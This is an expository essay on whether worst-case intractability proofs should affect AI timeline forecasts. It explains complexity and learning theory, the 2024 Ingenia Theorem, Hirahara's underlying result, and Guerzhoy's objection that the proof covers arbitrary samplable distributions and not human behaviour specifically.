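# When worst-case intractability results should and should not move AI timeline forecasts

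## What a worst-case hardness proof says and what a timeline forecast claims

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory or other resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Many of its best-known theorems show that no algorithm solves some problem quickly on every input, usually on the assumption that a famous conjecture holds. An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates by which AI will have some defined capability. Some writers argue that if learning to behave like a person is provably intractable, then human-level AI must be impossible, or at least very far off. Whether this inference works depends on what the proof establishes and what the forecast predicts, both of which are narrower than they look.

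### Running times, P and NP

Complexity theorists sort algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps. Exponential growth is the usual contrast: with 2ⁿ steps, each unit added to n doubles the work. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

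| Steps needed | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.4 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 8 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2ⁿ | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware hardly helps with the bottom row. A computer a thousand times faster handles an n about 10 larger in the same time.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates exponential growth with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad depends on how its ingredients combine, finding the best salad from n ingredients requires comparing 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With 30 ingredients and one second per salad, that takes 34 years. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good by itself requires only n checks, but the result may include ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple.

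P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it means looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

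Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which turn a fast solver for one problem into a fast solver for another. For example, map colouring is the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. To reduce map colouring to SAT, we give each country three true-or-false variables, one per colour, and write a formula requiring that every country has a colour and no two neighbours share one. The formula can be satisfied exactly when the map has a valid colouring, so a fast solver for SAT also gives us a fast solver for map colouring. SAT is therefore at least as hard as map colouring. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete,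 which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

### The small print

An NP-hardness proof shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem correctly on every input.

An algorithm that must work on every input must work on the most adversarial one, so a problem can be hard because of a few contrived cases that never arise in practice. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. No known polynomial-time algorithm handles every pair, but a quick test settles almost all of them.

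"The right answer" usually means exact or nearly exact success. Accepting less makes some problems tractable, but others stay hard. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives an example that stays hard, involving rules that classify data by a weighted sum of its features. Even when some rule of this form labels 99% of a data set correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. A reader therefore has to check how much success a given theorem rules out.

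"Polynomial-time" describes how an algorithm's running time grows as the input size n goes to infinity, and does not limit the running time at any particular n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, although only the slower one counts as efficient. The exponential algorithm takes about 22,000 steps at n = 1 billion, while the polynomial one already needs a number of steps with 3,011 digits at n = 2. Such extreme cases are rare, and Aaronson adds that polynomial time has matched practical efficiency often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two. But for some capabilities it is unclear what a growing n would mean. Human conversations have a finite length, and Aaronson doubts that a test of conversational ability generalises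 to arbitrarily long ones.

"Unless P = NP" makes the result conditional, and P ≠ NP remained unproved in early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, reports nothing on P versus NP. A day earlier, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Most of his colleagues share the belief, so a sceptic about hardness arguments gains little by attacking the assumption. More usefully, Fortnow notes that the answer may have little practical effect. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and P ≠ NP is compatible with SAT solvers and neural networks "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

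### Learning from examples

The hardness results that writers bring against AI mostly concern learning. The standard model is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs, each labeled by a target rule. It knows which class of rules the target belongs to, but not the target itself or the probability distribution that generates the inputs. It must produce a rule that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution, and it may fail with probability at most δ. An efficient PAC learner does this in polynomial time for every target in the class and every distribution. This is a worst-case requirement, since a learner that fails on even one combination of target and distribution does not meet it.

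Learning has two costs, the number of examples and the computing time, and they behave very differently. Suppose the target is a program of K bits, so that there are 2ᴷ candidates. Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any bad candidate survives all m is at most 2ᴷ(1 − ε)ᵐ. Pushing this below δ requires no more than

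m = (1/ε)(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples, or about 0.69K/ε when K is large. As a rule of thumb, K/ε examples are enough. With K = 1,000 bits, an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, m comes to 100 × (693 + 7), or 70,000. Any 1,000-bit program that fits all 70,000 examples is, with 99.9% confidence, right at least 99% of the time.

So few examples are needed here, at least while future inputs come from the same source as the examples. But the calculation gives no method for finding a program that fits them. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, too many to try one by one. As Servedio puts it, consistent rules are powerful "but they may be hard to come by". Hardness proofs about learning are usually about this search.

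A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are 1, and there are 2ⁿ such functions on n bits. With clean labels, a learner can quickly find one that fits, because each example gives a linear equation and school algebra solves the system. To prove that a search is hard, someone has to show that no fast method exists. Such proofs use reductions and rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, there would be a fast way to find a consistent rule in any reasonable class.

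Hardness can also depend on the form the learner's answer must take. A proper learner must output a rule of the same kind as the target, while an improper learner may output any rule that runs efficiently, including a much larger one. Servedio gives a case where this difference determines whether learning is hard. The targets are logical formulas made of three terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". The proof that proper learning is hard starts from a network whose nodes must be coloured with three colours so that no linked nodes match. Each node becomes a positive example in which only that node's bit is 0, and each link becomes a negative example in which only the two linked nodes' bits are 0. A three-term formula fits all these examples exactly when the network has a valid colouring, with one term for each colour. A fast proper learner would therefore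 solve an NP-complete problem.

An improper learner avoids this NP-hardness. Every three-term formula of this kind can be multiplied out, like an algebraic expression, into a long list of conditions joined by "and", each mentioning at most three variables. There are at most (2n)³ possible conditions, or 8 million for n = 100. The learner starts with all of them and removes each one that a positive example violates. The remaining conditions form an accurate rule, found in polynomial time. The targets and data are the same, so the NP-hardness came entirely from requiring a short answer in a particular format. Nobody imposes that requirement on a trained neural network, so a proof that covers only proper learners is weak evidence about what engineers can build.

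Some proofs also apply to improper learners, and those deserve more weight. Most of them rely on cryptographic assumptions. With public-key encryption, an eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her an example of correct decryption. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, in whatever form, she could break the cipher. So if the cipher is secure, there are efficiently computable rules that no efficient learner can learn.

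In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) obtained the first hardness results this broad from NP-hardness alone for rules that small circuits can compute, but only by limiting the data. In their construction, each target belongs to one SAT formula, and each useful example reveals the formula and one symbol of an encoded solution. A learner with only a few examples knows the formula but must still solve it. A learner with a number of examples proportional to n has seen most of the encoded solution and can reconstruct the rest. If SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, a constant-factor increase in data cuts the learning time from exponential to linear. The example is artificial, but it shows that whether a task is hard to learn can depend on how much data the learner has.

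### What a forecaster commits to

A forecast of even odds of human-level AI by a certain year is not a definite claim until "human-level AI" is defined. One possible definition is passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Aaronson also describes stronger variants that add vision, handwriting, dancing and sport, and remarks that many intelligent humans would fail them. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could give dates many years apart if they use different tests. The definition also determines which theorems are relevant. A capability such as "does this job as well as a competent person" tolerates mistakes and involves only the situations that arise in the job, whereas a worst-case theorem usually concerns algorithms that must be correct on every possible input.

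A theorem's relevance also depends on whether it is about building a system or about the tasks a finished system would face. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a remark about building, that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. A program could then simulate the brain, but no human could ever write it. The Ingenia Theorem, which Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024, is a formal claim of this type. If it applied to the methods developers use, it would bear directly on timeline forecasts.

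Arguments from the difficulty of tasks have a longer history and a looser connection to timelines. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, but concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that much of AI consists of heuristics for avoiding them. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) applies similar reasoning to mathematics. It argues that deciding whether a statement has a proof has such high computational complexity that no hardware people could build and use would be able to decide arbitrary instances. That argument depends heavily on the word "arbitrary". In November 2026 AI produced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, and this contradicts no theorem about the general problem.

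Human-level AI does not require a machine to solve the problems theorists call intractable in general, because people cannot do so either. Aaronson stresses that, as far as anyone can tell, these problems are at least as hard for humans as for computers. A proof that a task is intractable can therefore limit what a superhuman system could do without delaying human-level AI.

An argument from a hardness theorem to a later forecast date needs four more claims. First, building the system named in the forecast must be at least as hard as the formal problem in the theorem. A proof about proper learners doesn't support this claim if developers will accept any rule that works. Second, the hard inputs must occur among typical ones, since an algorithm that fails only on contrived cases may still be good enough. Third, the number of steps must become impractical at the sizes developers would face.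 An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical at n = 20 but not at n = 100, and the theorem doesn't establish where the real problem falls on that scale. Fourth, the extra computation must change the forecast date. A theorem that is true today was also true during every past advance in AI, so a forecaster who extrapolates from those advances has already counted any slowdown it caused, and needs a reason to think that the slowdown will get worse.

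## The 2024 proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) presents the Ingenia Theorem, which Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, proved with Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. Some of their colleagues had begun to treat trained AI systems as models of the human mind, and they wanted to show that this is a mistake. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so a machine could reproduce it in principle. But they argue that engineers cannot get such a machine in practice by training it on examples of human behaviour, and they offer a mathematical proof.

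### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof starts from a thought experiment in which a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. A chess position might be paired with a move, or an opponent who has just left the room angrily with a guess about why. From these examples, the engineer has to produce an algorithm that responds to new situations roughly as humans do.

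Real engineers mostly train on data scraped from the internet, often without its context. They rarely know who produced a given item or exactly what prompted it. Van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia much better conditions, in the form of five idealisations:

- (a) Dr. Ingenia can sample at random and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, errors or contamination.
- (c) Dr. Ingenia may use any method at all, including machine learning methods that nobody has invented yet.
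- (d) The method only has to succeed some of the time, and the resulting AI only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance.
- (e) An algorithm that meets this low standard is certain to exist.

These conditions are meant to give a lower bound on the task's difficulty. If the task is intractable for an engineer with every advantage, removing those advantages will not make it tractable. The reasoning is sound as long as the real task is a harder version of Dr. Ingenia's task and not a different one.

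Idealisation (e) follows from the assumption that cognition is computation, because the algorithm that generates human behaviour is itself a solution. The proof also assumes that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the only difficulty is finding the algorithm, as in Kalai's remark about the Turing test.

### AI-by-Learning

Proving anything about Dr. Ingenia's task requires stating it formally. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

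*Given:* an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like when D supplies a random situation. The other symbols mean the following:

- K is the maximum length of the program. The authors compare it to the memory that Dr. Ingenia has available, and note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more and so move to a larger K.
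- |B_s|/|B| is the chance level. It is the share of all behaviours that count as human-like in the situation, and so the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The authors simplify by treating the number of human-like behaviours as fixed.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability that the training produces such an A. Training can fail because the random samples were unlucky.

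ε(n) and δ(n) can each be any "non-negligible" function. A function is non-negligible if, for some fixed power d, it stays at or above 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, 1/n and 1/n⁵ are non-negligible, while 1/2ⁿ is negligible because it eventually falls below 1/nᵈ for every d.

Dr. Ingenia's method has to meet only a very low standard. Suppose that n is 100, that there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and that 8 of them are human-like in any given situation. Random choice then succeeds 0.78% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, the method must produce an algorithm that acts like a human 1.78% of the time, and must do so in only one training run out of a hundred. According to the Ingenia Theorem, no tractable method can meet even a standard of this kind.

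The proof puts few restrictions on the programs. Dr. Ingenia may choose any class of algorithms, such as neural networks, that can express at least simple feedforward networks, logical circuits or finite state machines. The authors think a richer class would be more realistic for human cognition, but the proof does not need one.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses a reduction from a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves call "somewhat unnatural". It has no special connection to human cognition. The input is an integer k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Whoever has to solve the problem also gets a promise that one of two cases holds:

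1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most k predicts y correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The question is which case holds. Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the function δ(n) in AI-by-Learning. The second case allows programs to beat a coin flip, but only negligibly. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the excess over one half is about 10⁻¹⁹.

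*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) is a critique of the theorem whose main objection concerns the distributions that the proof covers. It gives the bound differently, as 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, without the constant δ. The reduction would work with either bound, since both exceed 1/2 by a negligible amount, but only the original matches the theorem on which the proof relies.

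The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though a perfect program is very different from a useless one, because there are about 2ᵏ programs of size k. Confirming the first case directly means finding a good program among them, and confirming the second means ruling all of them out.

### From a fast learner to a contradiction

Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use M to build a fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. Given an instance of that problem, the algorithm treats each x as a "situation" and each y as the "human behaviour" in it. It sets K equal to k. There are now only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so the chance level is one half. The algorithm then works as follows:

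1. Run M on samples from the distribution. This yields some program A.
2. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it predicts y correctly.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Keep the program with the highest score.
5. Answer "yes, a perfect program exists" if this program does non-negligibly better than one half, and "no" otherwise.

In the first case, a perfect program of size at most k exists, so M's guarantee applies and each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance by ε(n). Enough runs will almost certainly produce one, and the test will pick it out. In the second case, no program of size at most k does noticeably better than a coin flip, so it doesn't matter what M produces. The test needs fresh samples here because a program might have memorised its training examples, and would score well on them without being able to predict new ones.

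In the earlier example, n = 100 and both δ(n) and ε(n) equal 1/100, so a run of M succeeds at least 1% of the time and a successful program is right at least 51% of the time. The chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The algorithm can test each of the 500 programs on 220,000 fresh samples and answer "yes" if the best score exceeds 50.5%. A standard bound on sampling error then puts the probability of a wrong answer below 1%, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". The testing takes 110 million predictions, which is little work for a computer. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n.

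A tractable method M for AI-by-Learning would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be intractable too. This result is the Ingenia Theorem. The proof uses no facts about humans, and it requires M to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies.

### What Hirahara proved

The intractability result for Perfect-vs-Chance comes from the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara. His 2022 paper, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, answered Ker-I Ko's 1991 question of whether it is NP-hard to learn efficient programs from examples. Most proofs in complexity theory still work if every machine in them gains access to the same extra source of answers, and Ko had proved that no such proof could settle the question.

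In Hirahara's theorem, the input is a size s and a circuit that turns random bits into examples. It is NP-hard to decide whether some polynomial-time program of size s predicts every label correctly, or no program up to a somewhat larger size, even with unlimited running time, has accuracy above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)). The larger size is s times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Perfect-vs-Chance covers only programs up to size k, so its second case requires less than Hirahara's theorem guarantees.

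The proof hides the labels behind a kind of encryption. To predict them much better than chance, a program has to contain enough random functions, which act as keys. A random function has no short description, so every key makes the program longer. The shortest program that works therefore contains the smallest sufficient set of keys, and finding the size of that set is NP-hard.

Hirahara's reduction is a randomised polynomial-time one-query reduction. It uses random bits to turn an instance of an NP problem, such as a SAT formula, into a single instance of the learning problem. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. The Ingenia Theorem assumes that some NP problems have no such algorithm. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it too.

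Hirahara describes this setting as lying between proper and improper learning. The learner has to answer with a program, which is the most general way to write down a rule, so the answer isn't restricted to a format like the three-term one in Servedio's example. But the program's length has to be within a small factor of the shortest one that works, a limit an improper learner would not face.

The length limit matters a lot. In the first case of Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program computes a parity function, so, as Hirahara points out, it is easy to find a rule consistent with the distribution. The hard part is deciding whether the rule has a short program. Any parity function on n bits has a program of roughly n bits, which lists which input bits the function uses. So if the length limit K is a little larger than n, a fast learner can handle all the hard instances that Hirahara's proof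 constructs.

This weakens the connection to real AI systems. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, while a situation described in a million 8-bit characters takes up 8 million, so K is 2,000 times n. The Ingenia Theorem remains true as a statement about all inputs, because some inputs combine a small K with a large n. But the theorem it relies on supplies no hard instances when K is that much larger than n, so evidence that learning is hard in that case has to come from elsewhere, such as cryptography.

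Extending Hirahara's result to improper learners would be difficult. Hirahara cites a proof by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao that reductions which fix all their questions in advance cannot show that improper learning is NP-hard, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Hirahara calculates that even a mild improvement in the size factor would settle the long-standing question of whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness.

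### The conclusions about timing, decoys and parts

Van Rooij and colleagues first use the theorem against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They describe building such an AI as a search through a space of possible systems. They argue that one can say a search is bound to succeed in practice only if one has a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists. The Ingenia Theorem rules out such a procedure, so the claim of inevitability contradicts it. This argues only against guaranteed success, and engineers often succeed with methods that lack a guarantee.

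They also consider it astronomically unlikely that anything engineers build "within the next few decades or so" will resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind. They allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for trivially simple situations, where n is small, but they expect the time and number of samples needed to become astronomical for situations of real-world complexity.

The part about samples does not follow from the theorem. With noiseless data, a number of examples proportional to K is enough, but the computation may take too long. The part about time is plausible if computation time grows exponentially and real situations lie far enough along the curve, but the theorem proves neither condition. "The next few decades" reflects the authors' judgement about where human life falls on that curve, which they do not derive from the proof.

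They also conclude that existing AI systems have not solved AI-by-Learning and are at best "decoys". Engineers produced these systems with procedures that finished in a feasible amount of time, or by cutting a longer procedure short, and no feasible procedure solves AI-by-Learning. The systems may seem human in casual use, but the authors expect careful tests to expose large differences from human behaviour, and they cite tests that they think have already done so.

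This claim is stronger than it may appear, because the standard in AI-by-Learning is so low. A system fails it only if its behaviour is human-like hardly more often than a random choice from all possible behaviours would be. The paper's further claim that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" need not mean a high error rate. 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a system that erred in one in a million of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁴.

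Van Rooij and colleagues argue, again by contradiction, that building human-like AI in parts, with separate systems for language, reasoning and perception, does not avoid the problem. If engineers could tractably build each part and tractably combine the parts, they would have a tractable way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out. At least one of the two steps must therefore be intractable, though this argument alone does not show which. Van Rooij and colleagues add that capacities such as language and reasoning are already general, because people can apply them to an unlimited range of situations, so the theorem applies to each of them directly. They do not extend it to narrow skills such as chess, where the rules and the board are fixed.

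The 2024 paper's claim about timing was in terms of decades, but two of its authors, van Rooij and Guest, have since made a stronger one. In their June 2026 article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they described the 2024 result as showing that machine learning would need astronomical resources to create human-level AI: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". In a Radboud University press release about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems can "never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

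Comparing an algorithm's running time with the life of the sun requires both a growth rate and a value of n for human situations, and the Ingenia Theorem provides neither. The sun has roughly 5 billion years left. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for that long at n = 87. But under the usual assumptions, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial growth, and it does not imply that the algorithm needs 2ⁿ steps. If it took 2^√n steps, which also grows faster than any polynomial, it would run for 5 billion years only when n reached about 7,600.

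The 2026 article makes more cautious claims about what current systems can do. In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem excludes only success "in a domain-general sense". Their position is therefore compatible with any forecast, however early, of when AI will match people at a fixed list of well-defined tasks.

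## Which distributions the proof covers

Engineers who want a human-like AI need a method that can learn from one source of data, human behaviour, but the proof of the Ingenia Theorem concerns methods that must learn from every source in a much larger class. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto raised this objection in a 2024 preprint and published it in 2026 in Computational Brain & Behavior, which had also published the theorem. The revised text, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), argues that the letter D changes meaning between the description of Dr. Ingenia's task and the proof.

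### Two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of situations and of the behaviours that humans may display in them. In the proof, however, D is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance instance, which can be any samplable distribution, meaning one from which a polynomial-time program can draw examples. Guerzhoy points out that the appendix of the 2024 paper requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution D".

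The two meanings lead to different claims about fast (polynomial-time) learners:

- No learner succeeds on every D: for every fast learner M, there is a samplable D on which M fails.
- No learner succeeds on the human D: every fast learner M fails on the distribution of human situations and behaviours.

The proof establishes that no learner succeeds on every D. To conclude that engineers cannot build human-like AI by learning, one needs the claim about the human D, which does not follow. Imagine a world with only two learners and two distributions:

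| | Human behaviour | Output of a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | succeeds | fails |
| Learner B | fails | succeeds |

No learner in this world succeeds on every distribution, but learner A succeeds on human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of overlooking this possibility to calling a particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have at most two variables in each clause, and a fast algorithm solves all such formulas.

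Taken literally, however, the claim about the human D is trivially false. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour, so a "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program would succeed at once. Nobody knows the program, so nobody can write this learner, but it exists as a mathematical object. Similarly, no single SAT formula is intractable, since an algorithm can have the answer built in. Complexity theorists avoid such tricks by asking for one method that handles a whole family of problems, so van Rooij and colleagues had a good reason to consider many distributions at once. But their family includes distributions that have nothing to do with people.

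In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) says the proof does show that, under standard assumptions, there are samplable rules that systems of this kind cannot learn. Guerzhoy considers this well known since Valiant's 1984 work. That is a little ungenerous, because Hirahara's theorem derives the hardness from NP-hardness, whereas older results assumed secure cryptography, though neither version involves human beings.

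### Photographs and brightness

Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" to show how little the proof depends on its subject. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its best-known contest, programs assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, every step of the proof still holds. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012.

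Guerzhoy lists three possible explanations: the formal problem does not capture what people mean by "this task is intractable", the proof contains an error, or engineers succeeded at ImageNet even though it is intractable. To exclude the last possibility, Guerzhoy uses a simpler task, telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too, but a program only has to average the pixel values. A learner can find the cut-off by sorting its training images by average brightness and finding where the labels change.

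The proof has no step that uses the breadth of human cognition, so breadth cannot explain why it should apply to people and not to photographs. This matters because a defender of the theorem might reply that ImageNet is a narrow task with a fixed list of answers, like chess, and van Rooij and colleagues do not apply their result to chess. Judging brightness is also a narrow task, although the images can have any number of pixels.

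Guerzhoy calls the reduction incorrect but accepts that it works if D can be any samplable distribution. It is clearer to say that the formal theorem is correct but misnamed. "AI-by-Learning" is the problem of learning any efficient rule from examples, provided a short enough program for the rule exists.

This also means that the theorem does not give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one in five ways, including perfect data and a very low standard of success, but they made it harder in one way by requiring a method that works on every samplable distribution. As Guerzhoy observes, nobody has shown that learning from arbitrary distributions is never harder than learning from human data.

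### Possible replies

One reply is that the proof covers only samplable distributions. Guerzhoy reports that both the 2024 paper and van Rooij, in a post on X, treat this restriction as significant. It rules out distributions too complicated for any feasible process to generate, and some classes of rules can be learned from far fewer examples once those are excluded. If human thinking and the events people respond to are efficient processes, the human D is samplable too.

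But many samplable distributions look nothing like human behaviour. A program can flip 1,000 coins and label the result with the parity of a hidden subset of them. It can also label each string with one bit of a cryptographic hash, whose output is designed to look random. Guerzhoy adds that samplability does not rule out a D that consists mostly of strings no person would write. Human data, by contrast, are highly structured. Photographs contain objects made of parts, and the moves of human chess players obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human behaviour is nevertheless "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but the 2024 paper does not contain one.

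A more promising reply starts from Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that humans can in principle compute any computable function "aided by pen and paper". Their proof does not need this claim, but one could try to use it to repair the theorem. The argument would be that if people can carry out any algorithm, then human behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of every algorithm, including those that no fast learner can learn.

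This repair overlooks that people who carry out an algorithm have usually been told the steps. If the situation includes a written procedure, the learner sees it too and needs only the general skill of following instructions. A short program can do this, since an interpreter for a programming language executes whatever program it receives. The hard problems in learning theory, by contrast, are hard because the learner has to infer a hidden rule from examples.

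Guerzhoy makes two other points against the repair. The first is that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down, while removing those steps may make the problem unnatural. Guerzhoy's extreme example is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a secret random key as long as the message. No learner can predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither can a human, so this failure would not put an AI below human level.

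Guerzhoy's other point is that people may only ever execute algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the training data contain Python code for all of them, Guerzhoy thinks the learning problem is very likely tractable. This is right for a list of moderate length. With a million known algorithms, an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the formula for the number of examples gives 100 × (13.8 + 6.9), or about 2,100. Running every algorithm on every example takes about 2 billion runs, which is feasible if each run is short. But "close to known ones" is a much larger set, since there are 10⁶⁰ ways to chain ten of the million algorithms together, too many to try. Known code also doesn't reveal a secret key. Guerzhoy's answer therefore shows that the repair needs an argument, but not that the argument must fail. Guerzhoy also acknowledges that nobody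 has written code that produces human-like behaviour in general, or shown that it can be written.

The repair would also require almost all human behaviour to be unlearnable, not just some of it, because the standard in AI-by-Learning is very low. In the earlier example it was 1.78%, where chance was 0.78%. Suppose 90% of human situations were completely unlearnable, and an AI guessed at random in those and behaved like a human in half of the rest. Its overall success rate would be 0.9 × 0.78% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.7%, well above the standard. The low standard makes the theorem about arbitrary distributions more impressive, but it also makes it much harder to defend the claim that no fast learner meets the standard on human data.

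Demanding that people who call human-level AI inevitable produce a tractable procedure for building it does not answer the objection either. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that every learner fails on human data. For example, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network succeeded on ImageNet although they had no proof that it would.

The main text of the June 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest does not address the objection about D.

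### No free lunch, and inductive bias

The step from "every distribution" to "our distribution" also causes confusion about the no-free-lunch theorems. In machine learning, these theorems imply that all learners have the same average performance on new inputs across all possible rules.

For example, there are 8 possible three-bit inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign each input a 0 or a 1. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of five inputs. Eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the remaining three. For any unseen input, four of these rules give 0 and four give 1, so any prediction is correct under half of them. Averaged over the eight rules, every learner therefore has the same accuracy on the unseen inputs.

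Suppose that the label in all five examples equals the input's first bit. Only one of the eight remaining rules, "copy the first bit", depends on a single bit, so a learner that prefers such simple rules will choose it. If the learner's problems tend to have simple answers, it will usually be right about the other three inputs. A preference among rules that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. By the theorem, no bias helps on average over all rules, but a bias can help greatly on the rules that actually occur.

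Gyges makes the same point about optimisation algorithms in *Counting Arguments and AI*. The theorems would matter in practice only if people drew their problems at random from all possible problems, which they don't. The 2024 proof is a reduction and doesn't depend on counting possible situations, so Gyges is mistaken to call it a similar "counting argument" based on the roughly 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation.

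The Ingenia Theorem is much stronger than a no-free-lunch theorem because it holds even when the learner is guaranteed that a short program fits the data, which excludes nearly all rules. With inputs of 20 bits, the number of possible rules has over 315,000 digits, while the number with programs of up to 1,000 bits has at most 302. With so few candidates, the examples contain enough information to find a good one, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

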